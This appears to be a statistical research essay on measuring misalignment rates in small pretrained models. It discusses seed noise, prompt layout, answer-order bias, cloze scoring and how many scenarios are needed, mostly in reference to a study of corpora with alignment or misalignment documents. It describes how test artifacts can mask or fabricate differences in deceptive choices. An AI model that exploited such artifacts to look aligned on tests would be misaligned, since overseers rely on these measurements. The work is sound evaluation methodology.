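The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one very low score lowers it sharply. For the misaligned choices it is 21.6, so the ratio is 21 × 21.6 ÷ 34, or about 13. For the aligned choices it is 62.4, so the ratio is 21 × 62.4 ÷ 66, or about 20.

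A stronger effect can lower the ratio. If the best model chose the misaligned action 1% of the time instead of 9%, the largest difference would grow from 42 points to 50, but the ratio would fall from 13 to about 3. In practice the ratio would probably fall less, because rates close to zero usually vary less.

Taking the noise from a single model doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio then depends on which model is used. If the researcher counts misaligned choices, the ratio is 5.6 with the noise of the 9% model and 31.5 with the noise of the 51% model.

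This rarely matters for capability benchmarks, because researchers nearly always count correct answers and the scores tend to be close together, which makes the two kinds of mean almost equal. But statisticians who publish rates face a similar problem. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets rules for when a US health statistic is precise enough to publish. Under one rule, the confidence interval can be no wider than 130% of the proportion. An interval 28 points wide is 35% of a proportion of 80%, which passes, but 140% of the remaining 20%, which fails. The standards therefore allow an agency to publish the 80% figure with a footnote warning that the 20% figure may be unreliable.

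For misalignment rates, the simplest solution is to leave out both divisions and use the largest difference in points divided by the noise in points. This gives 42 ÷ 2 = 21 whichever action the researcher counts. Rates already share a unit, so there is little reason to rescale them. The unnormalised ratio also works for scores that can be zero or negative, such as the difference in bits-per-byte between two actions, where dividing by the average could give a meaningless result.

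Some evidence favours normalising. Heineman and colleagues compared different measures of signal, and the difference divided by the average had an R² of 0.57 with decision accuracy, against 0.46 for the plain difference. However, they changed only the signal measure and kept the same noise measure, so they didn't test a difference in points divided by noise in points. They also used only capability benchmarks.

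### More corpora produce larger differences

The largest difference tends to grow with the number of corpora, even if the corpora all have the same effect. With a standard deviation of 2 points and normally distributed scores, the expected gap between the highest and lowest score is:

- 2.3 points for two corpora;
- 4.1 points for four;
- 6.2 points for ten;
- 7.9 points for 25.

The unnormalised ratio would therefore average about 3.9 in a study of 25 identical corpora and 1.1 in a study of two. Heineman and colleagues could ignore this effect of the number of corpora when they compared benchmarks, because every benchmark used the same 25. The effect matters when a researcher compares a ratio from four corpora with one from 25, or treats a particular value as good enough.

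If the four corpora were identical, chance alone would push the ratio above about 3.6 in 5% of experiments. The ratio of 21 is far above this, so noise of 2 points could not plausibly explain the whole pattern. Without the corpus containing alignment documents, the ratio falls to 10. When only the unfiltered corpus and the one with misalignment documents are compared, it is 3, barely above the threshold of 2.8 for two corpora. A high ratio across several corpora therefore shows that a test can separate the most different ones, but it may not separate every pair.

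An alternative is to divide the standard deviation of the corpora's scores by the noise, which is close to how Magnusson and colleagues described the spread. For the four models this is 18.7 ÷ 2, or about 9.3. This ratio is the same whether the scores count aligned or misaligned choices, and it stays near 1 when the corpora have identical effects, however many there are. The standard deviation also seems to work almost as well as the largest difference. In the comparison of signal measures, dividing each by the average gave R² values of 0.566 and 0.569, respectively.

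### Nobody has yet validated the ratio on dispositions

All 30 benchmarks in *Signal and Noise* test knowledge, mathematics or code. Later work has also measured capabilities. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models, describes using the ratio to choose among tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, with a separate bits-per-byte suite for models below 1 billion parameters. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reuses the DataDecide corpora and decision accuracy, and its target is average accuracy on the same ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

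*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), a study of small Hindi models, considered a test closer to a disposition. This was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The researchers dropped it and three other benchmarks, citing a weak relationship with training progress, unstable scores or a poor signal-to-noise ratio. This is only weak evidence against disposition tests, because their ratio was a benchmark's average score divided by its standard deviation across checkpoints, which doesn't measure differences between corpora. If models trained on every corpus scored a steady 45% on a misalignment test, the test would have a very high ratio but be useless for comparing the corpora.

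The Olmo team's reason for removing BoolQ may be more relevant. Models tended to swing between mostly giving the more common answer and mostly giving the less common one. A misalignment test with two lettered options could have a similar problem if a model swings between A and B. If the researcher presented every scenario in both orders, such a model would score close to 50% whatever corpus it was trained on, so both the noise and the signal would be low.

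Heineman and colleagues also studied only noise from training, and left the effect of prompts and other test settings to future work. A ratio calculated from one prompt format could therefore look good even if another format would reverse the ranking.

Validating the ratio would require scores on several disposition tests from small and large models trained on the same corpora. Researchers could then check whether tests with higher ratios also have higher decision accuracy. DataDecide's released checkpoints would allow this up to 1 billion parameters, but its corpora differ mainly in sources and quality filters, and none targets text about AI. Models trained on them may have misalignment rates much closer together than 9% and 51%, in which case even a well-designed test could have a low ratio.

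## How much does a score change when only the random seed changes?

Measuring how much a score changes with the seed requires training the same model several times on the same corpus, because the checkpoints of one run can't show how much a second run's scores would differ. Few groups have done this, and they mostly measured capability, though they also tested some of the runs for gender bias.

### Fifty runs on one corpus

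van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended Pythia, a family of open models made for studying how training works. They trained nine more copies of the models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, which makes ten runs per size including the originals. Every run used the same code, settings and corpus (the Pile, about 300 billion tokens of English text). The seed changed the initial weights, the order of the documents and the way the software packed them into training sequences.

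Average accuracy varied little between models of the same size trained with different seeds. On four of the eight benchmarks, no model did better than guessing, so stable scores there mean little. On the other four, which included ARC Easy and PIQA, only two runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. These were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, and both had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error during training.

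Only two of the 50 runs were bad, but both were among the ten at the largest size, which is also the closest to what a researcher on a modest budget would probably choose. If one run in five goes wrong at that size, an experiment with two corpora and one run each has a 36% chance of including at least one bad run. Ten runs are too few to estimate this rate well. A spike in the loss curve is a warning sign, so a researcher could repeat any run that has one, provided they set this rule before looking at the disposition scores.

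van der Wal and colleagues also looked for an earlier warning. They used a statistical model to sort checkpoints into five states according to properties of the weights, such as their average size and variance. The two bad runs left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy fell. However, the method needed about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably, so it would save little compute.

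### The average is more stable than the answers

Two models can have the same accuracy and still answer many questions differently. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how often they agree, after allowing for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means two models always give the same answer, and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model with the seed 0 model of the same size. κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, perhaps because the models all started with the same wrong default answers. By step 10,000 it had fallen to about 0.5, where it stayed. With four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

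With the same κ, two models could get identical scores on a misalignment test and still disagree on about a quarter of the scenarios. Suppose two models trained on the same corpus both choose the misaligned action in 45% of 500 scenarios. They would agree on 50.5% of the scenarios by chance (0.45² + 0.55²), so a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on about 75% and disagree on the other 124 or so. Each model is the only one to choose the misaligned action in about 62 of those, so the disagreements cancel out and the rates are the same.

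The 124 disagreements won't usually cancel exactly. If each is equally likely to go either way, independently of the rest, the gap between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of √124, or about 11 scenarios, which is 2.2 percentage points. With 4,174 scenarios, as in the test by Tice and colleagues, and the same rate of disagreement, it would be about 0.8 points.

A longer test therefore reduces the part of seed noise that comes from disagreements over individual items. It doesn't help if the seed shifts the answers to many items in the same direction, for example by making one model more inclined to deception in general. Only more training runs can average out such a shift.

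Data from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) help to separate the two parts. The team trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing the initial weights but keeping the data in the same order. When they scored the models on 100 selected HellaSwag questions instead of all 10,042, the standard deviation across seeds rose from 0.21 points to 2.06. If the models disagreed independently on each question, a test one hundredth as long would produce this tenfold increase. On HellaSwag, then, the models seem to differ almost entirely in which questions they get right rather than in general ability.

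Shortening ARC Challenge to 100 questions, about a twelfth of its length, raised the standard deviation across seeds from 0.80 to 1.80. If the seeds' disagreements on individual questions were independent, it would have more than tripled, so the seeds may also differ in some broader way on this test. The comparison is rough because the 100 questions were not a random sample.

The table compares seed noise in these models with the standard error from the choice of questions. That standard error is the reported 95% interval divided by 1.96. In COPA, a model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

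| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU, answering with a letter | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
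| MMLU, scoring the answer text | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Madaan and colleagues correctly conclude that seed noise is generally well below the 95% interval, but that interval extends almost two standard errors on each side. Seed noise exceeded one standard error on five of their 14 tests. It can also exceed one standard error in fine-tuning, where a pretrained model learns from a smaller set of examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning project, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error.

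The two MMLU rows show that seed noise can depend on how a multiple-choice test is scored. When the models had to answer with a letter, they scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and seed noise was more than twice as high as when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts. One likely reason is that a model that can't use the format tends to pick the same letter repeatedly, and that letter differs from seed to seed.

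Scoring with probabilities instead of counting correct answers also reduced noise, though by less than the published ratios suggest. On ARC Challenge, the average score divided by its standard deviation across seeds rose from 46 to 382. Both averages include the 25% that a model would get by guessing. If we count only the part above 25%, the ratios are about 17 and 26, an improvement of about 50% instead of eightfold.

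### Do seeds differ in bias?

The tests in *PolyPythias* that come closest to measuring dispositions concern gender. CrowS-Pairs measures how often the model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a less stereotyped version. Simple Co-occurrence Bias measures how often it prefers a male word to a female one in a simple template. A third test, from the grammar benchmark BLiMP, checks whether the model prefers sentences with correct gender agreement, so it is closer to a capability test.

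The models consistently began to learn gender agreement and suddenly developed a strong preference for male words between steps 100 and 1,000, but their bias scores varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues plot this spread but give no figures for it. They suspect it comes from unreliable benchmarks, with too few or badly written items, rather than real differences in bias.

This explanation is plausible, but the models did respond differently to these sentences, since every seed was tested on the same items and comparing probabilities involves no random sampling. We don't know whether the seeds that looked more biased on these sentences would also look more biased on a new set.

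Two fairly easy checks could show whether seeds differ in overall bias or only on individual items. The first compares the spread of scores across seeds with the spread that disagreements over individual items would produce alone. For a test with 250 pairs, a stereotype rate of 60% and a κ of 0.5, those disagreements would give single-run scores a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so a much larger spread would suggest that seeds differ more generally. The second splits the items in half and tests whether the seeds that look most biased on one half also look most biased on the other. *PolyPythias* reports neither check, but the models are public, so anyone could run both without training anything.

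An older paper, *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), offers more direct evidence. The researchers trained 25 copies of BERT with different initial weights and data orders. BERT has about 110 million parameters and fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. They then trained small classifiers on top of each copy to identify which person a pronoun refers to, and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. Their bias score was the correlation between the gender the system associated with each occupation and the actual share of women in that job. A score near 1 means the system's associations closely follow the job statistics.

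Accuracy was steady across seeds, at 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Training the classifiers caused some of this variation, but not most of it. When the researchers averaged five classifiers per seed, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.05 when they grouped the same results at random.

So the pretraining seed clearly mattered, but it is less clear that some seeds produced models with more gender bias *in general*. A correlation of 0.45 over 60 occupations has a standard error of about 0.10, so the scores would spread by nearly as much as they did if the seed only changed how models treated particular occupations.

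Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 more classifiers on each of five seeds, and found a correlation of 0.37 for seed 0 and 0.57 for seed 1. The difference had a p-value of 0.009, calculated with a method that accounts for the choice of occupations. But they seem to have picked seed 1 because it looked unusual. Five seeds make ten pairs, and a simple correction for ten comparisons raises the p-value to about 0.09. Seeds probably differ somewhat in bias, but the evidence is too weak to say by how much.

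Either explanation would make a single run's score misleading, but the remedy depends on which one is correct. If the problem is quirks about particular items, a researcher can write more items, which is much cheaper than training more models.

### An ablation with 25 seeds

*The MultiBERTs* also includes a rare comparison of how different pretraining data affects a measure of bias, with 25 runs per condition. The researchers randomly swapped gendered pronouns in the training text, which should weaken the link between gender and occupation.

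They first trained each of the 25 existing models for a further 50,000 steps on the altered text. The average bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). This comparison was relatively precise because each model served as its own baseline, which removed much of the seed noise. A comparison of two independent runs, one with the altered text and one without, would have shown a higher correlation with the altered text about one time in seven, assuming a standard deviation of 0.11 for both kinds of run.

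They then trained 25 new models on the altered text from the start. These had an average correlation of 0.19, lower than the 0.26 of the models that received the altered text only at the end, but the p-value was 0.13. The way they calculated this p-value matters a great deal:

| What the calculation allows to vary | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

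Someone who allowed only for seed noise would have reported a clear effect, but the test had only 60 occupations, and even 25 seeds per condition could not make up for that.

Most pretraining ablations resemble the comparison from scratch. Giving two runs the same seed doesn't make them a matched pair, because their training batches contain text from different corpora. The runs can share their initial weights, but it is uncertain how much noise this would remove.

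### Can checkpoints stand in for repeat runs?

Heineman and colleagues used 20 extra models of 1 billion parameters to justify measuring noise from a single run's checkpoints. Ten differed only in their initial weights and ten only in the order of their data. The researchers averaged the scores of each run's last checkpoints to smooth out short-term changes, then calculated the standard deviation of those averages across runs. When they compared this with the noise among a run's final checkpoints across benchmarks, the R² between the two measures was 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

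This correlation means that benchmarks with unstable checkpoints also tend to have large differences between seeds. The two kinds of noise could still differ in size, and a researcher needs to know whether they do to put an error bar on a gap of 6 points. Some of the correlation may also come from simple properties of the benchmarks. Both measures are standard deviations divided by an average score, so both tend to be high for a short test or one on which models score close to zero.

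The substitute might still work for dispositions, since a short or badly written bias test should be noisy by either measure. But the agreement figures in *PolyPythias* give reason to doubt this. Late in training, each model's answers kept moving closer to its own final answers, while its agreement with seed 0 stayed at about 0.5. The last few checkpoints of a run will therefore often agree on questions that models with different seeds answer differently.

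This problem could be worse for dispositions. The preference for male words appeared by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. If the seed affects how strong such a preference becomes, and the preference then persists, checkpoint noise won't reflect the difference between seeds.

The PolyPythias models could be used to test how checkpoint noise compares with seed noise for gender bias, because each run has 154 public checkpoints. A researcher could calculate the bias scores of the late checkpoints for all ten seeds at 410 million parameters and compare the variation within runs with the variation between them. Without such a check, it is safer to treat checkpoint noise as a minimum for seed noise.

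### Which predictions converge

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how similar the models' next-token predictions were across five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability and grows as their predictions differ more.

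Between about steps 16 and 256, models trained from different seeds became much more alike, because they were all learning how common each word is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context in different ways, even though they were all still getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started.

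Models trained with different seeds made the most similar predictions on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". Their predictions differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they were further apart at the end of training than before it began. This probably matters for dispositions, because the two actions in a scenario usually differ in words like "report" and "conceal". Two models could have almost the same average prediction error and still favor different actions.

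The order in which models learn things seems to be more robust. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports consistent phases of behaviour in a study of 1,418 model instances, counting checkpoints separately. These include the PolyPythias and 18 new models, trained with six seeds for each of three architectures.

Grammar scores are also usually stable across seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 3,264 combinations of a grammatical phenomenon and an experimental configuration, using a learning score from 0 to 1. The median gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring seeds was 0.02, but in a tenth of the combinations it was 0.16 or more.

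### Is one seed enough?

Tice and colleagues trained one model per corpus and justified this by citing the stability of training. The evidence supports this for the average error in predicting text, the timing of the main phases of learning, and average accuracy on long tests of capabilities. For these measures, the result of one run without loss spikes is usually close to what another run would give.

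The evidence that scores are stable across seeds is much weaker for unfamiliar material. Sellam and colleagues trained their BERT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models from different pretraining seeds agreed 90% of the time on ordinary test items, but 82% of the time on items designed to mislead a model that relies on shallow cues such as shared words. Accuracy on the misleading items varied by nearly 20 points across seeds. A scenario about an AI deceiving its developers may be closer to the misleading items than to the ordinary ones, at least for a small model trained on ordinary web text.

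None of these studies measured a misalignment rate, so how much that rate varies with the seed is unknown, but they suggest a plausible range. At the low end, changing the seed would only change answers to individual scenarios. With a κ of 0.5, the gap between two runs' scores on the 2,671 article questions would have a standard deviation of about 1 point. Even the 6-point effect of the misalignment documents would be too large to attribute to the seed.

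At the high end, misalignment rates would vary between seeds as much as accuracy did on the misleading sentences. That accuracy had a range of 20 points among 25 seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points for one run. Variation of that size could hide the 6-point effect and would make the 14-point effect of filtering borderline, but it is far too small to explain the 36-point effect of the alignment documents. One seed is therefore probably enough to show that the alignment documents worked, but not to rank corpora whose misalignment rates differ by only a few points.

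## How much does a score change when only the prompt changes?

Measuring prompt noise takes less compute than measuring seed noise, because a researcher can put the same questions to one trained model in many forms without training another. A score can change with the wording and layout of the prompt, the order of the options, the letters labeling them, and whether the model has to choose a letter at all. In models below about 2 billion parameters, option order, letters and answer format distort scores the most, and they can hide a real difference between two corpora or create a false one.

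### Wording and layout

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only features that shouldn't affect a prompt's meaning, such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation after "Answer". They sampled ten layouts for each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points of accuracy, and the largest gap they found was 76 points.

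A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the choice of layout could also change which model scored higher. When one of two Llama 2 models (13 and 70 billion parameters) led by at least 2 points in one layout, switching layouts gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A longer test in a single layout would only have made a researcher more confident in a ranking that another layout reverses.

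These models are old and the smallest had 7 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to a model with 400 million. Sensitivity to layout persisted in larger models, so there is no clear trend to extrapolate to smaller ones. Two models in a pretraining ablation also share an architecture, so they may react to layouts more similarly than these models did, though Sclar and colleagues didn't test such pairs.

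*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid answer matching and from scoring by probability. It tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 templates. Scores varied much less when another language model judged the answers. Small base models, however, often can't write an answer intelligible enough to judge. For these models, researchers will probably have to keep using probabilities and check several prompt layouts.

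### Answer order and letters

Base models also prefer some answer letters to others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. All the models showed a substantial bias involving the letter A. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter whatever the question. The bias remained when the researchers moved the option labelled A to other places in the list, so its position can't fully explain the bias.

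With the options in their usual order, the models seemed to give quite different answers. After the researchers averaged over different orders, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every answer, regardless of their size or training data. A difference in which answer letters models prefer can therefore look like a difference in opinion. The nearly equal probabilities aren't very surprising for questions about the respondent's sex or health insurance, which give a language model little to go on.

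More recent models still have this problem. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested two Qwen3 models on 1,200 four-option questions, with eight orders for each question:

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one order | 49% | 67% |
| Chance that two orders lead to different answers | 42% | 28% |
| Questions whose answer changes in at least one order | 77% | 55% |
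| Accuracy after averaging four orders | 55% | 71% |

Two random guesses among four options would differ 75% of the time, so the smaller model is still well above guessing.

Even smaller models can ignore the content of the options almost completely. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) asked eight instruction-tuned models to choose between a correct answer and an invented one. A model with 135 million parameters scored 97.5% when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 19% when the correct answer came first and 80% when it came second. If the options had been an aligned and a misaligned action, the order alone could have made the smaller model look almost perfectly aligned or misaligned.

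These preferences are also unstable. When Abbas and colleagues compressed eight models by storing their weights in 4 bits instead of 16, how often each model chose the first option changed significantly, by up to 11 points overall. On one set of science questions, a 360-million-parameter model's rate rose by 59.5 points. Training with another seed or corpus changes the weights far more than compression does, so two runs may well have different letter preferences.

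A model can also be biased toward "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. After compression, the 135-million-parameter model's share of "yes" answers on BoolQ fell from 58% to 19%, although it could hardly distinguish true from false before or after. A researcher who asks "Would you deceive your developers?" therefore also needs questions where "yes" is the aligned answer.

Worked examples in the prompt can add further bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one set of five examples made position bias worse in several models, including Qwen3-1.7B. It suggests that correct answers may be spread unevenly across the letters. A researcher can balance the letters, but in a disposition test each example also has to show somebody choosing an action. If all the examples show the aligned action, they may change the tendency the test is meant to measure.

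### Choosing a letter or scoring the text

Cloze scoring compares the probabilities of the answer texts instead of the answer letters. The options never appear together in the prompt, so their order can't affect the score.

For weak models, cloze scoring usually gives a clearer signal than asking for a letter. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing language models, compared the two formats on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, the eight weakest models scored close to chance when choosing a letter but above chance with cloze scoring. The strongest model scored 94% when choosing a letter and 69% with cloze scoring.

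Models learn to answer multiple-choice questions by letter during training. Gu and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model that began to do this on MMLU only after about 400 billion tokens. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, says that models below about 1.5 to 2 billion parameters often struggle with the letter format, although longer training helps.

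A 400-million-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens has had only a tenth as much training text as that larger model had when it began to use letters. Tice and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, including the billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. A standard small ablation has neither that much text nor those questions. Researchers could add the same multiple-choice data to every corpus, but they would still need to check that it worked, for example by asking very easy questions with the answer options in both orders.

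Cloze scoring has its own difficulty, which is that some answers are simply more common phrases than others. Dividing by length corrects for this only in part. Another method, known as PMI (pointwise mutual information), compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:":

PMI score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | "Answer:")

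In the earlier scenario about an accounting error, "tell the manager about it" had a probability of 2⁻³⁰ and "say nothing" had 2⁻²². Suppose their probabilities are 2⁻³⁶ and 2⁻²⁴ when the prompt is only "Answer:". The scenario then raises the first by 6 bits and the second by 2, so telling the manager is the preferred action, even though its probability is lower.

Gu and colleagues recommend PMI for benchmarks whose answers contain unusual words, and dividing by the number of characters for several others. They could compare the methods by accuracy, but that comparison isn't possible for a disposition test.

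The choice of format can greatly change a measure of bias. Some BBQ questions describe two people and ask which of them did something, such as commit a crime, when the text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". Llama-3.2-1B gave this answer 0.6% of the time with cloze scoring and 47.8% of the time with letters. The cloze result alone would suggest that the model nearly always picks a person without evidence. One possible reason for the gap is that "unknown" is an improbable continuation when the prompt doesn't list it as an option.

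Abbas and colleagues also checked whether the two formats agree about changes in a model, which is closer to what a corpus comparison needs. Across 64 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, the changes measured with letters had a correlation of only 0.10 with those measured by cloze scoring. Given the noise in each measure, the correlation could have been as high as about 0.77. It was still only 0.13 after averaging the letter scores over more orders.

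One of their models, with 1.7 billion parameters, shows how far the results can diverge. According to the scoring method, compression changed its accuracy on the same 2,000 questions by:

- +9.8 points with cloze scoring, averaging the log probability over tokens;
- +0.8 points with cloze scoring, without that averaging;
- −13.6 points with letters, in the original order;
- −7.3 points with letters, averaged over both orders.

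Abbas and colleagues recommend using cloze scoring for small models and accepting an effect only when different length corrections agree on its direction and significance. Just one of their ten significant cloze results met this rule when they tried two other corrections. The rule is strict, but I think it suits disposition tests, which have no answer key for checking the scoring method.

### Why balancing the order doesn't restore the signal

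If a researcher labels the answers with letters, presenting every scenario in both orders keeps a preference for one letter from shifting the average. But if a model always picks A, its answers still contain no information about which action it prefers.

Suppose a model decides a share q of the scenarios by their content and the rest by position. If m is its misalignment rate on the scenarios it decides by content, the observed rate is:

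observed rate = q × m + (1 − q) × 0.5

For example, let m be 45% for a model trained on one corpus and 9% for a model trained on another, a true gap of 36 points. If both models decide only 15% of scenarios by content, the observed rates are:

- 0.15 × 0.45 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 49.3%;
- 0.15 × 0.09 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 43.9%.

The gap has shrunk to about 5 points. Alignment documents could therefore change a small model's preferences as much as Tice and colleagues found, and the effect could still look minor. In a test of 500 scenarios, only 75 would contribute to the comparison.

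The formula can shrink a gap between two models when q is the same for both, but it can create a gap only if the corpora lead to different values of q. For example, if both models have an m of 20%, but one answers 60% of scenarios based on content and the other 30%, their observed rates are 32% and 41%. This 9-point gap comes entirely from the difference in q, which reflects how well each model handles the test.

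Something like this may have happened in Tice and colleagues' personality tests. The model trained without text about AI scored higher on the dark traits, such as psychopathy, than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that it had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave, which moved its answers closer to chance. Chance is 50% on TRAIT, so removing text about AI could make a model look more psychopathic just by making its answers more random.

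### What a rate of 45% can mean

The formula also gives a baseline near 45% for very different behaviors. The model may decide every scenario by content, with a slight preference for the aligned action, or it may decide only a tenth of them by content, always choosing the aligned action in those, and answer the rest by position.

The answers in the two orders can separate these cases. The table shows three hypothetical models that all score 45% on 500 scenarios:

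| Misaligned action in both orders | Aligned action in both orders | Action changes with the order | Decided by content (q) | Rate on those scenarios (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 275 | 0 | 100% | 45% |
| 100 | 150 | 250 | 50% | 40% |
| 25 | 75 | 400 | 20% | 25% |

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, define the flip rate as the share of questions whose answer changes when the options are reordered. They show that the unevenness of a model's letter choices exactly equals the flip rate multiplied by how unevenly the changing answers fall on the letters. An even split between A and B therefore doesn't prove that a model is reading the options.

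Tice and colleagues measured how often their base models answered A over both orders, and most prompts gave between 40% and 60%. A model can fall within that range even if content decides few of its answers. Suppose its chosen action changes with the order in 80% of scenarios, and it answers A in both orders in 55% of those and B in both orders in the other 45%. It would answer A 54% of the time overall, although content would decide its answer in only 20% of scenarios.

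Low misalignment rates are easier to interpret. A scenario where the action changes with the order always contributes one misaligned choice out of two, so it can't move the rate away from 50%. The model trained with alignment documents scored 9%, so it must have chosen the aligned action in both orders in at least 82% of the article questions, on average across the layouts, which clearly shows that it could use the format. For the unfiltered model, which scored 45%, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 10%.

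The alignment documents may therefore have reversed preferences the model would otherwise have had, or given it preferences where it would have had none. Either would be a real effect of the corpus. Tice and colleagues released their models and questions, so anyone could count the agreements to find out which happened.

A model that chooses between two actions effectively at random on each prompt will pick the same one in both orders half the time, so q would appear to be 50% when it is really zero. Using more layouts reduces this error. If the random choices were independent across eight prompts, the model would choose the same action every time in fewer than 1% of scenarios. Real prompts resemble each other, so accidental agreement would probably be more common than that.

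Probabilities can recover some of the signal that is lost when only the chosen letters are counted. Suppose a model gives A 70% when A is the misaligned action and 80% when A is the aligned one. It chooses A both times, so the count is one misaligned choice and one aligned choice. But the aligned action received 30% in the first order and 80% in the second, an average of 55%, so the model slightly favours it. Khan and colleagues found gains from averaging over orders, which suggests that small models have weak preferences of this kind as well as a stronger preference for a letter.

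Averaging can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Ok and colleagues found that combining an order with its reverse lowered the flip rate partly by making the model give the same wrong answer consistently. On a disposition test, nobody could tell such an answer from a real preference, which is a good reason to report the flip rate before averaging as well as the final score.

### What an error bar over eight prompts covers

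The standard errors that Tice and colleagues calculated from their eight prompts show how much the average might change with other similar prompts. However, treating the eight as separate samples mixes variation between layouts with the effect of option order, which isn't chosen at random. Every layout appears once in each order, so a constant order effect cancels out of the average but still widens the error bar.

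For example, if all four layouts give 55% in one order and 35% in the other, the average is 45% for every layout. The standard error over the eight results is about 3.8 points, even though changing the layout makes no difference. It would be better to average the two orders within each layout, subtract one model's average from the other's, and measure how much that gap varies across layouts. With only four layouts, a 95% interval would have to extend about 3.2 standard errors on either side of the average gap, compared with about two for a large sample.

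The error bar leaves out seed noise, item sampling error, and the effect of any change that none of the eight prompts makes. All eight begin by telling the model that it is an artificial intelligence, and all ask for a letter. Cloze scoring or reworded scenarios could give different results. For the tests after post-training, the researchers chose prompts for their low order bias, so those error bars describe prompts that work fairly well, not the full range a researcher might have tried.

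## How many questions, prompts and training runs are needed?

An error bar for the gap between two corpora has to combine the errors from questions, prompts and training runs. It is easiest to add them one at a time, starting with one model, one prompt and questions that are unrelated to each other.

### Independent questions

If a model prefers the misaligned action in a share p of n independent scenarios, the standard error of that share is:

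standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

The error is largest when p is 50%, where it is 3.5 percentage points with 200 scenarios and 0.8 points with the 4,174 that Tice and colleagues used.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs. The researcher first chooses a significance level, which is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and a power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. Common choices are 5% and 80%. If each model answers its own set of scenarios and both rates are near 45%, the number of scenarios per model is:

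n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ gap²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 standard errors correspond to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,550 scenarios per model, while detecting a 36-point gap, the size of the effect of alignment documents, takes about 30.

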